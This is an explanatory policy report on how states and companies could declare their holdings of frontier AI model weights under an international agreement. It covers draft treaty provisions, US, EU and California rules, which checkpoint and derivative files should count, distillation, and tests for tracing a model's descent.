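# Declaring national and corporate inventories of frontier model weights under an AI agreement

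## What a declaration of model weights is and why an AI agreement might require one

A declaration of model weights is a formal list, submitted under an agreement, of the trained AI models that a state or company holds as stored files. Treaties on other dangerous goods have long called for similar lists. The parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty provided inventories of their capital ships, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare the factories that made chemical weapons. Researchers have proposed international agreements to pause or limit the development of advanced AI. Powerful models would already exist when any such agreement began, so its drafters would have to decide whether to require parties to declare the models they hold, and its inspectors would have to judge whether any declarations were true.

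### Weights, training and running a model

Current AI models are neural networks, long sequences of arithmetic operations that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output a network gives for an input depends on the numbers used in these operations, called the model's weights. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's outputs in response to inputs.

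A training process, not an engineer, sets a model's weights, and people cannot read them in any useful sense. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) observes that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. An inspector who opened a weights file would see a very long table of numbers, and would have to run the model to learn what it can do.

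The size of the file depends on the number of weights and the precision at which the developer stores each one. A model with one trillion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each takes up 2 terabytes. A consumer portable hard drive of that capacity costs around a hundred dollars. Copying the whole file over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than half an hour.

Running a model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change its weights, but it costs far more than storing them. The weights have to be in the memory of specialised AI chips while the chips process each request. Nvidia's H100, the chip that much of the policy literature uses as a unit of measurement, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model needs 25 of them just to hold its weights. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 25 would cost nearly $800,000.

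Training changes a model's weights. Developers usually measure the scale of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips carry out. Pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, starts with an untrained network and adjusts its weights using huge datasets until it has general abilities. Post-training is any later training, for instance to make the model follow instructions or write better computer code. It can take much less computation than pre-training because it builds on abilities the model already has.

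### What a limit on training leaves in place

An agreement that halted all large training runs would still let owners run the models they already have. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban large-scale training, intend this. They want to preserve access to current AI services, and they name existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of monitored chips. They acknowledge that this is safe only as long as no existing model is dangerous to run. Once developers have trained a system that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, or one that could substantially automate AI development, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive measures than their draft contains.

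In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously meet that description, but that judgement quickly became outdated. According to IFP, a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. An agreement signed now would start with a stock of models much stronger than those that existed when the draft was written.

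Old models can also be improved, most obviously through further training. The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for this post-training, compared with 10²⁴ FLOP for training a new model. Reaching the post-training limit takes only modest hardware. The largest cluster the draft would allow outside monitored facilities is 16 H100s, which by its estimate perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. At that rate, they would reach the limit in about 73 days. A model can also improve without any change to its weights. According to the notes to the draft, someone could discover a way of phrasing and arranging prompts that makes an old model perform much better on a critical test.

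### What a declaration could be for

Scher and colleagues write that declaring the assets of concern is often the first step in a restrictive treaty. For AI models, the most basic use of a declaration is to fix a baseline. Their draft treats all training on an AI "created before this Agreement entered into force" as post-training, which puts it under the lower ceiling. To apply that rule, inspectors have to know which models existed on that date. If they find an unfamiliar model three years into the agreement, its holder can say it was finished before the rules applied, and the file itself may not show whether that is true. With a dated list, the inspectors only have to determine whether the model is on it or descends from one that is.

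A list also ties a party to a statement that others can later show to be false. Once a party has signed an inventory, a single undeclared model is a breach, and an accuser no longer has to prove when, where and with how many chips it was trained. The draft protects whistleblowers who report falsified declarations, and an engineer who knows of a model missing from a signed list has something definite to report. A party bent on cheating will file a false list, but it then has to keep its staff, records and later filings consistent with that list for as long as the agreement lasts.

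Finally, inspectors need to know what to test. The draft lets its technical body evaluate only models produced by declared training or post-training within the agreement's limits. That excludes a model that a company finished the year before the agreement and never trained again, however capable it is. If the model were listed in a declaration, inspectors could select it and ask to examine it.

A declaration also creates a security risk, because an inventory of a country's most capable models, with their holders and locations, would be valuable to a thief or a rival intelligence service. When the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 to collect much less than this from American companies, it called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should be stored. A drafter has to weigh how much each entry would help an inspector against how much it would help someone who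 stole the list.

### Correct and complete

Suppose a traveller declares two bottles of wine and a watch on a customs form, and an officer opens their suitcase and finds exactly those items. The search shows that the form is correct, but not that it is complete, because the traveller may have a second suitcase. The officer cannot find that out by searching the first one, however carefully.

Inspecting declared items does not by itself show whether the holder has left others out. Every system of declarations has this problem, but physical goods are easier to track because someone has to make, sell and transport them, and they take up space. A navy that hides a battleship has one fewer in its harbour. The central difficulty with declaring model weights is that copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original unchanged. An inspector can confirm that the declared file exists and is the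 model its holder says it is, but the file is identical whether it is the only copy or one of fifty. Destroying it in front of witnesses would not show whether other copies remain.

Evidence that a declaration is complete therefore has to come from somewhere other than the declared files. This is one reason many researchers would rather count chips, which are scarce, bulky and expensive. MIRI's *Summary*, a short version of the Scher draft by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls software considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons and proposes controlling the hardware for that reason. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, concludes that states could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

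### The US reporting duty of 2023

As of December 2026, no international agreement in force appears to require anyone to file an inventory of model weights. The closest requirement came from domestic law and was short-lived.

In October 2023 the Biden administration ordered the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Under Section 4.2 of the order, companies had to report on an ongoing basis their training plans, their safety test results, "the ownership and possession of the model weights", and the physical and digital measures that protect the weights. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations,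 or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The 10²⁶ threshold was a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made the reporting quarterly. A company would notify the bureau if it was conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then ask questions, including who owned and possessed the weights, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year.

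As a template for an inventory, the rule has the limitation that training a model or acquiring a large cluster would have triggered reporting, but holding weights would not. A firm that bought or received a finished model, and had neither trained one itself nor acquired a large cluster, would have had nothing to report. A company could also have stopped reporting after seven consecutive quarters with no new activity, even though it might still have had all its models on its servers. According to the Federal Register notice, the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. The US government would have learned a good deal about who was building what, but its record of existing models would have had few entries at first and become less complete as companies stopped reporting models they still held.

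The proposed reporting rule never took effect, as far as the public record shows. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, recorded the rule as not finalised in November 2024. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

The AI Diffusion Rule, also from the Biden administration, limited the export of weights for models above a compute threshold. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes these limits as the first of their kind. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that this announcement was itself a rule under the law on congressional review, and the law firm Pillsbury concluded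 that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. Even if the department enforced it, an export control like this would restrict where weights may go without producing a list of who has them.

### A draft treaty that registers chips and runs

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the fullest available text of a possible agreement to halt advanced AI. The United States and China would form an Executive Council in which each has a veto, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of verification. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would not have to be reported. Other articles would ban research that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, and would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year of suspicious sites in any one country.

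The parties register their larger clusters of AI chips and report each training run above 10²² FLOP before it begins. The run report must include the training code, the training data and an estimate of the computation involved. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and the technical body can ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, the saved states of a model during training. The body would thus learn of new weights above the lower threshold as they were created.

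No article requires parties to list the weights they already hold. The notes to the article on training partly explain why. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and they had released the weights of many of them for anyone to download. According to the notes, nobody can realistically stop people from running these released models, but an agreement can still block major changes to them through post-training. The case against an inventory is hard to dispute for the released models, since a list of every copy of a downloadable file would be impossible to compile and would serve no purpose.

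The argument does not apply to weights that a company has not released. Those files have a known owner, a limited group of people with access and, at least at first, a limited number of copies. The draft treats released and unreleased models alike, and the better defence of that choice is based on monitoring chips. If inspectors really can see what every large cluster is doing, the holder of a hidden model can neither run it on a large scale nor train it much further. The model would then be of little use, and a list of weights would add cost and friction for a small gain in confidence.

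The strength of that defence depends on how well inspectors can monitor inference. The authors say it would be much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, and that it is unclear how hard inference would be to monitor. A chip that runs a declared model for customers may look much the same from outside as one that runs an undeclared model for weapons research. The more capable existing models are, the more inspectors need to know which weights the chips are running. The draft's withdrawal rules have the same problem. A party that leaves must cooperate in showing that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous systems afterwards, but the draft's specific measures for this are to remove or disable its large chip clusters and the equipment that could make more, which would leave it with its model weights.

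The paper comes closest to proposing an inventory in an appendix that sketches a hypothetical path to a full agreement between the two countries. At an early stage, they would exchange confidential disclosures every year on their "high-consequence AI systems", covering each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware but not its weights or algorithms. Other countries could voluntarily report how many large models they have above an agreed threshold. A list of systems in service can omit a stored model that nobody is currently running, but a negotiator could plausibly expand it into a list of stored weights.

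### The diplomatic position in late 2026

The most recent multilateral text is the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November. The signatories include France, Japan, Canada, the United Kingdom, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Developers commit to disclosing the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to being able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also acknowledge the danger that people will remove safeguards from models, but wish to preserve the benefits of open-weight development. They want immediate results in several areas, including verification. None of the commitments requires a signatory to say which weights it holds,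 so a company could honour all of them without mentioning a model it had trained and stored.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a weights declaration, are at an earlier stage. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts new government talks on AI among the key results of the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but warns that worries about intent, access, verification and security could easily disrupt the talks. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two presidents to issue a joint statement after a session planned for September. IFP wants the US government to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, which suggests that much of the groundwork is still missing.

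*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI governance into concrete claims that each side can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, termed oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. "We held these models, and no others, on this date" is one such claim, although it is much harder to check that there were no other models than to check the ones listed. According to Shih and colleagues, the mechanisms under discussion vary in maturity, and finding arrangements that both governments would accept will take further research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

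## Which files count: checkpoints, fine-tuned variants and compressed copies

An agreement has to define what counts as a model before a party can state which models it holds. Training and adapting a single model produces hundreds or thousands of files, and someone who obtained the right ones could run the model or continue its training. The definition in the *Glossary* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, includes weights from pre-training, intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuned models. It does not mention the compressed copies, add-on files and fragments that developers also store.

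### What one developer stores

A hypothetical developer trains a model with one trillion weights for 100,000 steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of data and the training program adjusts the weights. The developer saves the full state of the run every 500 steps, which gives 200 saves. It then starts 40 post-training branches from the finished model, perhaps one for computer code and another for customer service, and keeps 25 saves from each. It also makes 300 adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change the model's behaviour when loaded alongside it. Together these make 1,500 different sets of weights.

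Each full save takes about 14 terabytes, seven times what the weights alone need. The rest is optimizer state, extra numbers that the training program keeps for every weight to decide how to adjust it next. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during training, puts a full snapshot at 14 bytes per weight, including two for the weight itself. The 200 saves add up to 2.8 petabytes. At the consumer price of about $100 for 2 terabytes, storing them would cost around $140,000, so a developer that can afford to train such a model has little financial reason to delete any of them.

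Published practice suggests that 200 saves is a modest number. According to *BitSnap* (2025), a paper on compressing checkpoints, researchers typically save every few hundred steps. The first training stage of OLMo 3, an openly released model, ran for 1,413,814 steps. The late checkpoints listed in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) are 1,000 steps apart, and saving at that interval throughout the stage would have produced about 1,400 checkpoints.

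Developers do not keep every checkpoint they save. *XLM* (2025) describes a software package with a tool that keeps only milestone checkpoints. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes a small speech-recognition project in which the number of retained checkpoints varied from run to run. An inspector therefore cannot work out from a run's length how many checkpoints should still exist.

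The 40 branches and 300 adapters are assumptions, and the example leaves out small experiments. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the Ling team, which developed an openly released model with a trillion weights, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion weights each to study which designs were most efficient. A definition without a lower limit would put all of these models on the list.

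### Finished models, checkpoints and branches

The case for listing finished models is strongest because developers put these files into service. But "finished" is a poor legal term, since the model in use may not come from the last checkpoint. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports on a 120-billion-weight model that was trained to step 5,184 but publicly released from the checkpoint at step 5,161. The Kenyan speech project chose the checkpoint with the lowest error rate rather than the newest. A duty to list the last checkpoint of each run would have missed the model in use in the first case and could have missed it in the second.

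Late checkpoints are almost as valuable as finished models. The checkpoint from step 99,500 of the example run would perform nearly as well as the one from step 100,000, so a developer that listed only the latter could hold a nearly equivalent model without declaring it. Intermediate checkpoints can also be combined to produce a finished model. Developers usually end pre-training by making gradually smaller adjustments to the weights, but the Ling team replaced this phase with merging checkpoints. Early checkpoints are close to worthless. The public checkpoints of OLMo 3, for example, start at step 0, when the network has learned nothing. A sensible rule would therefore include checkpoints only from some point in the run onwards.

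Optimizer state isn't needed to run a model, but *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls it essential for restarting training. Under an agreement that limits training, inspectors could use it to see which runs a developer could quickly resume. Exempting it would also let a party hold a complete model in files classed as optimizer state. In the set-up described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each save of a 70-billion-weight model takes about 840 gigabytes, or 12 bytes per weight, and four of those bytes are a high-precision copy of the weight itself. The simplest solution is to treat optimizer state as part of the checkpoint it belongs to.

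Post-training branches should have their own entries because they can differ from the base model, and from each other, in the abilities that worry the parties. One branch may refuse to help with cyberattacks while another excels at them. There is less reason to list each of the 25 saves within a branch, since most will resemble the saves before and after them. The earlier saves still matter if the developer added safeguards late in the branch, because they would lack those safeguards.

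### Adapters, compressed copies, merged models and fragments

Adapters could be left off the list because an adapter does nothing without the model it was made for, and a company may make hundreds of them for individual customers. But an adapter can add a specialised skill or undo a model's safeguards, and an inspector who tested only the base model would not notice. Drafters could exempt all adapters from the list but require the developer to provide any adapter on request.

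Developers also make smaller copies of a model by rounding its weights to fewer bits, which is called quantisation. At 4 bits per weight, the example model shrinks from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes and fits in the memory of seven H100 chips instead of 25, often with little loss of ability. The smaller file has a different hash, the short code computed from a file's contents, so a list of hashes would not identify it as the same model. Anyone who has the original can make such a copy, so a separate entry would reveal little about what the holder can do. But the definition has to state that a rounded copy counts as a copy of the model. Otherwise, a party could list the original, delete it and claim to hold nothing on the list.

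Merged models raise a similar problem, because a developer can average the weights of two or more compatible models and get a working model without further training. *Article II* of a draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters through "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Plain averaging and rounding do not obviously fit this definition, so a duty that applied only to the products of training runs could miss both. A duty can cover the merged models that a developer has saved, but it could not sensibly cover every possible merger, since any mixing ratio gives a new model.

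The number of files also depends on how the training software saves the model. A large run usually spreads the model over many chips, each of which saves its own part. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes checkpoints that record where each part belongs, so a run can resume on a different arrangement of chips. Other software saves only what has changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives 5 to 20 gigabytes for such a partial save of the 70-billion-weight model, and *LayerCheck* (2026) describes a system for post-training that avoids rewriting layers that change slowly.

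A partial save is useless alone, but with an earlier full save it can reproduce the whole model. File size is therefore a bad test of which files count. *BitSnap* reports compressing weights 16-fold and optimizer state twofold, which would cut a 14-terabyte save to about 6 terabytes. A better test is whether the holder could assemble a complete set of weights from the files it controls, alone or with a partner.

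### Compute, capability or descent

An agreement needs a threshold to keep trivial models off the list, whatever kinds of file it covers. Laws most often use training compute, the number of operations used to train the model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the same threshold can apply to models of any design. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data.

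The estimate is approximate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept an error of 30%, so a company could honestly report 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations for a model that took 1.04 × 10²⁶. A compute threshold can also split the checkpoints of a single run. If the example run took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the duty applied above 10²⁶, the checkpoint from step 50,000 would be exempt and the 100 later ones would count.

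More seriously, compute is becoming a worse guide to ability. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data rapidly raise what developers can achieve with a given amount of computation. Increasingly capable models therefore fall below a fixed threshold, while more models also exceed it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold within months. For the EU's lower threshold of 10²³, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites the research group Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models, with another 126 possible. A compute threshold can also miss distilled models, because the Commission does not count the computation that went into the model they learned from.

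Measured capability is closer to what the parties care about. EU law uses it alongside compute, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But someone must test each model before anyone knows whether it belongs in the inventory. Testing 1,500 sets of weights would be a large project, and the results would depend on the prompts and tools the testers used. A half-trained checkpoint could fail every test yet pass after a few more weeks of training. The Commission also says it does not tie "high-impact capabilities" to a fixed level, so a model that was as dangerous as before could drop off a list as its rivals improved.

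The third option is to list models by descent, so that any model made from a listed model is also listed. This covers fine-tunes, rounded copies, merged models and adapters, all of which can be powerful even though making them takes little computation. But this rule cannot be used to choose the first models on the list, and it misses models trained from scratch. It can also miss a model whose ancestor was too insignificant to list. The 120-billion-weight model in *Reversible Foundations*, for example, grew in stages from a model with 2 billion weights, which few agreements would list.

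These methods work better together because their weaknesses differ. An agreement can use compute to determine which original models go on the list, descent to add whatever developers make from them, and a power to designate models by capability to add any that the other two criteria miss.

### How three laws treat modified models

The EU guidelines contain the most detailed official test for modified models. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used computation "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. Its *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below this level. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the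 law. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose fines.

A one-third threshold is far too high for an inventory. A company that fine-tuned the example model would need almost 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations to cross it, which is hundreds of times the 10²³ that Scher and colleagues would allow for any post-training. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, notes that the threshold is only a presumption and that the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, but holders compiling a list need a rule they can apply themselves. Oddly, a company that cannot find out or estimate how much computation went into a systemic-risk model uses a third of 10²⁵ instead, which for the example model is 20 times lower than the threshold for a company that knows the figure.

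The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. Any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle". The Commission adopted this broad reading because distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Under this reading, the example developer's base run, 40 branches and 300 adapters are a single model. That makes sense for a law that assigns continuing duties to a provider, but an inspector would learn almost nothing from an inventory with one entry.

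EU law also concentrates on models that reach the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models never released to the public may still be covered, and the guidelines give the example of internal use that is essential to a company's services. It is harder to tell whether the law covers a model that sits unused in storage, but a weights declaration has to include such models.

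California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Its definition of a "covered model derivative" included unmodified copies, copies with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, certain fine-tuned copies, and copies combined with other software. A treaty could borrow much of this list.

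The clause on fine-tuned copies needs fixing first. Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Fine-tuning with less computation would have created a derivative, but only if it also cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the clause would have excluded a fine-tuned copy that cost $2 million to make from both categories, and the copy would have met the definition again only once someone combined it with other software. All 40 of the example developer's branches could be excluded this way.

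*California SB 53* (2025), which did become law, uses a simpler definition. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Several modest rounds of training are therefore added together, whereas a test of each round alone could miss them all. Every branch in the example would be a frontier model from its first step, because its total includes the base run's 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

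California's SB 53 does not require a new report for every version of a model. A developer must publish one when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, and large developers describe in their own published frameworks how they decide what is substantial. A treaty could not leave that decision to the party under inspection. A better standard is whether outsiders can verify who and what a definition covers, which California's Department of Technology must consider when it reviews SB 53's definitions each year.

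### 4,500, 1,500 or 41 entries

If the example developer keeps three replicas of everything to protect against disk failures, a rule that counts every stored file gives 4,500 entries. This is the only rule under which inspectors would know where the copies are, and it makes any copy in an unlisted place a breach. However, a thief who obtained the list would also know where to find the copies. The list would also be out of date almost immediately. A developer that saved once an hour would create 72 new copies a day during training, and routine repairs and backups would create and delete more. Inspectors would find discrepancies at every visit, nearly all with harmless causes, and would struggle to recognise one that resulted from a violation. The count of 4,500 also assumes that each save is one file. If the software wrote every full save in 1,000 pieces, the list would grow to about 3.6 million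 entries.

Counting distinct sets of weights gives 1,500 entries, however many replicas the developer keeps. An inspector who finds a weights file on a server can check whether it matches an entry, and late checkpoints and unusual branches are included even if they never became products. However, the inspector does not learn how many copies exist or where they are. Most of the entries would also be of little interest, and the total depends on whether compressed versions count separately. If they do, keeping 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the last save in each branch would add 80 entries.

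Counting only the base run and its branches gives 41 entries. An inspector could read the whole list, ask about each entry and test a good share of the models. The list would change only when the developer started a new branch, so an unexplained change would stand out. But an unfamiliar file would be harder to judge, because the list alone would not show whether it was the 14th save of a declared branch or a model that the developer had concealed. The list would also omit the 300 adapters, and the developer would have some freedom to decide when a new experiment was different enough to be a new branch.

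The best compromise is probably for the developer to file the 41 entries and keep the record of all 1,500 sets at its own site, where inspectors can consult it and choose items to examine. The filed list would then be short enough to use and would reveal little if stolen. Nobody would have to file a count of copies, which inspectors could not confirm.

### Weights that anyone can download

Counting copies of openly released weights serves no purpose. Nobody can know the total, and even if a company's own copies were counted perfectly, it could delete them all and download the model again the next day. The same is true of weights that someone has stolen and posted online.

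The test should be whether the public can obtain the file, not which licence it carries. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties only if the licence permits free use, modification and distribution and the model does not pose systemic risk. A licence that forbids commercial use disqualifies a model from this exemption, but it makes no difference to an inspector, because the file is just as easy to download.

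A party could still file one shared entry for a public model, giving the exact version released, its developer, the release date and the computation used to train it. Every other holder could then refer to that entry instead of filing its own. The entry would also help inspectors rule out files on a server that match the public release.

The developer should also declare what it did not release, since publishing one model in a family does not make the others public. Open developers often withhold part of what they made. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of research models, includes 386 saved training states, and its documentation explains what is missing. The developers saved a full state every 20 billion tokens during training, but for most of the run they published only every other one. They also withheld two side branches of one model and the state from which the second branch started, so outsiders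 cannot recreate that branch from the release. A company that publishes a finished model may similarly hold private checkpoints, optimizer state and stronger variants.

Private modifications of public models need the same treatment. A commentary on an early version of SB 1047, *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, observed that most open models are derivatives and that the bill left responsibility for their safety with the original developer. In an inventory, the duty to declare has to fall on whoever holds the new weights, because the original developer usually does not know who has modified its model. To spare hobbyists and small firms, the duty could begin at a set amount of additional training. The 10²³ operations that Scher and colleagues propose as the ceiling for post-training would be a natural upper bound for that threshold.

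## Whether distilled models count, and how descent can be tested

A rule that any model made from a listed model must also be listed is easiest to apply when the new model contains the old one's weights, whole or altered. In distillation, a developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The student gains abilities from the teacher but not its weights, so their files may have no numbers in common.

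### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one token. After "The capital of France is", a teacher might give "Paris" 95% and spread the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens. In one form of distillation, the developer runs the teacher and the student on the same text and adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities resemble the teacher's. Training minimises the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The sum is zero only when p and q are equal for every token. The student learns from the teacher's second- and third-ranked tokens as well as its first, but the developer needs the teacher's full probabilities, which outsiders can rarely get.

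The other form needs only the teacher's text, so a paying customer can use it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes how the developer sends the teacher a list of questions, stores the answers and trains the student on the pairs. For each token in an answer, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the student gave that token. The penalty is 4.6 for a probability of 1% and 0.7 for a probability of 50%. As training lowers the total penalty, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

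In distillation, only text or probabilities pass between the teacher and student models. The student can have a different design and far fewer weights. Even with the same design, it would start from different random numbers and end up with different weights. Many students instead start from a finished model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, is a Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. Its starting weights came from Qwen and some of its abilities came from R1, so a lineage record needs to include both sources.

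### Arguments for and against listing students

The argument for listing distilled models is that models with dangerous abilities could otherwise stay off the inventory. If a rule covered only inherited weights, a party could declare one model, train a second (the student) on its answers, and leave the student undeclared without breaking the rule. This can take little training. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on about 1,000 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The Qwen model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 39.8% to 53.4%. MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that distillation can also remove a closed model's safety mechanisms, so the student may lack them.

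The argument against counting distilled models is that the class has no clear boundary. Web pages now contain a great deal of AI-generated text, so a developer that trains on them is using the output of models it never chose and cannot identify. Deliberate use of model output is also hard to delimit. X-Coder, one of the models that Rawat and colleagues examined, learned from code that several reasoning models had written in response to prompts from yet another model. When Rawat and colleagues looked for test models with no history of distillation between them, they mostly chose pairs from different American companies, reasoning that most leading models may already have learned from each other. If a model counted as a descendant of every model it had learned from, the list could include almost every recent model.

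A developer's own records may not settle the matter either. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model, was trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation states. The makers of this open model had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, so inspectors should expect honest mistakes in what companies declare about training data.

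The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 is one example of how a law could cover distilled models. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and to any model produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to one of these if the distilled model's own computing cost exceeded $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that would bring it closer to California's SB 53, whose definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation. Anyone citing the distillation clause as current law should check it against the amended act.

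As treaty language, the 2025 wording has several gaps. It would not cover a student at least as large as its teacher, or one that cost $4 million. "Supervised learning" might not cover a developer that used the teacher to grade its model's answers during reinforcement learning. Somebody would also have to measure whether the student has "similar or equivalent capabilities" before the clause applies. The European Commission's lifecycle rule would not fill these gaps, because it does not cover a rival's student.

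### Comparing the weights

An inspector who has both models' weights can usually tell whether one model contains weights from the other. The distance between the two sets of weights is hard to interpret on its own, because nobody knows in advance how close two unrelated models should be. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calculates how often a match as good as the observed one would occur by chance.

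Each layer of a network contains thousands of small units, in an arbitrary order set by the random numbers from which training started. If one model descends from another, each unit will resemble the unit in the same position in the other model. In unrelated models, a unit's closest match could be anywhere in the layer. The test pairs the units by similarity and measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. It then calculates a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models were unrelated.

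Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design, which gave 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The test identified every related pair, with p-values too small for the software to represent. Llemma, one of the models, was trained on another 750 billion tokens after it split from Llama 2, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly classified them as unrelated at all four checkpoints.

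This version of the test assumes that the models share a design and that nobody has altered a file to disguise its origin. A second version drops both assumptions but no longer guarantees the error rate. In practice, it gave values close to zero for every related pair, even after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, and it behaved as a p-value should on 141 unrelated pairs. It can also find borrowed parts, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

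This is strong evidence of weight-based descent, though an agreement would still have to let inspectors compare secret files, perhaps on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have checked. But the test cannot detect distillation, because Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if they started from different random numbers, even if one learned everything from the other's output.

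### Questioning the model

Inspectors who can't read a model's weights can still prompt it and study its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave models thousands of short random prompts and recorded the next token each model produced. If a suspect model matched its supposed parent significantly more often than it matched any unrelated control model, they concluded that the two were linked.

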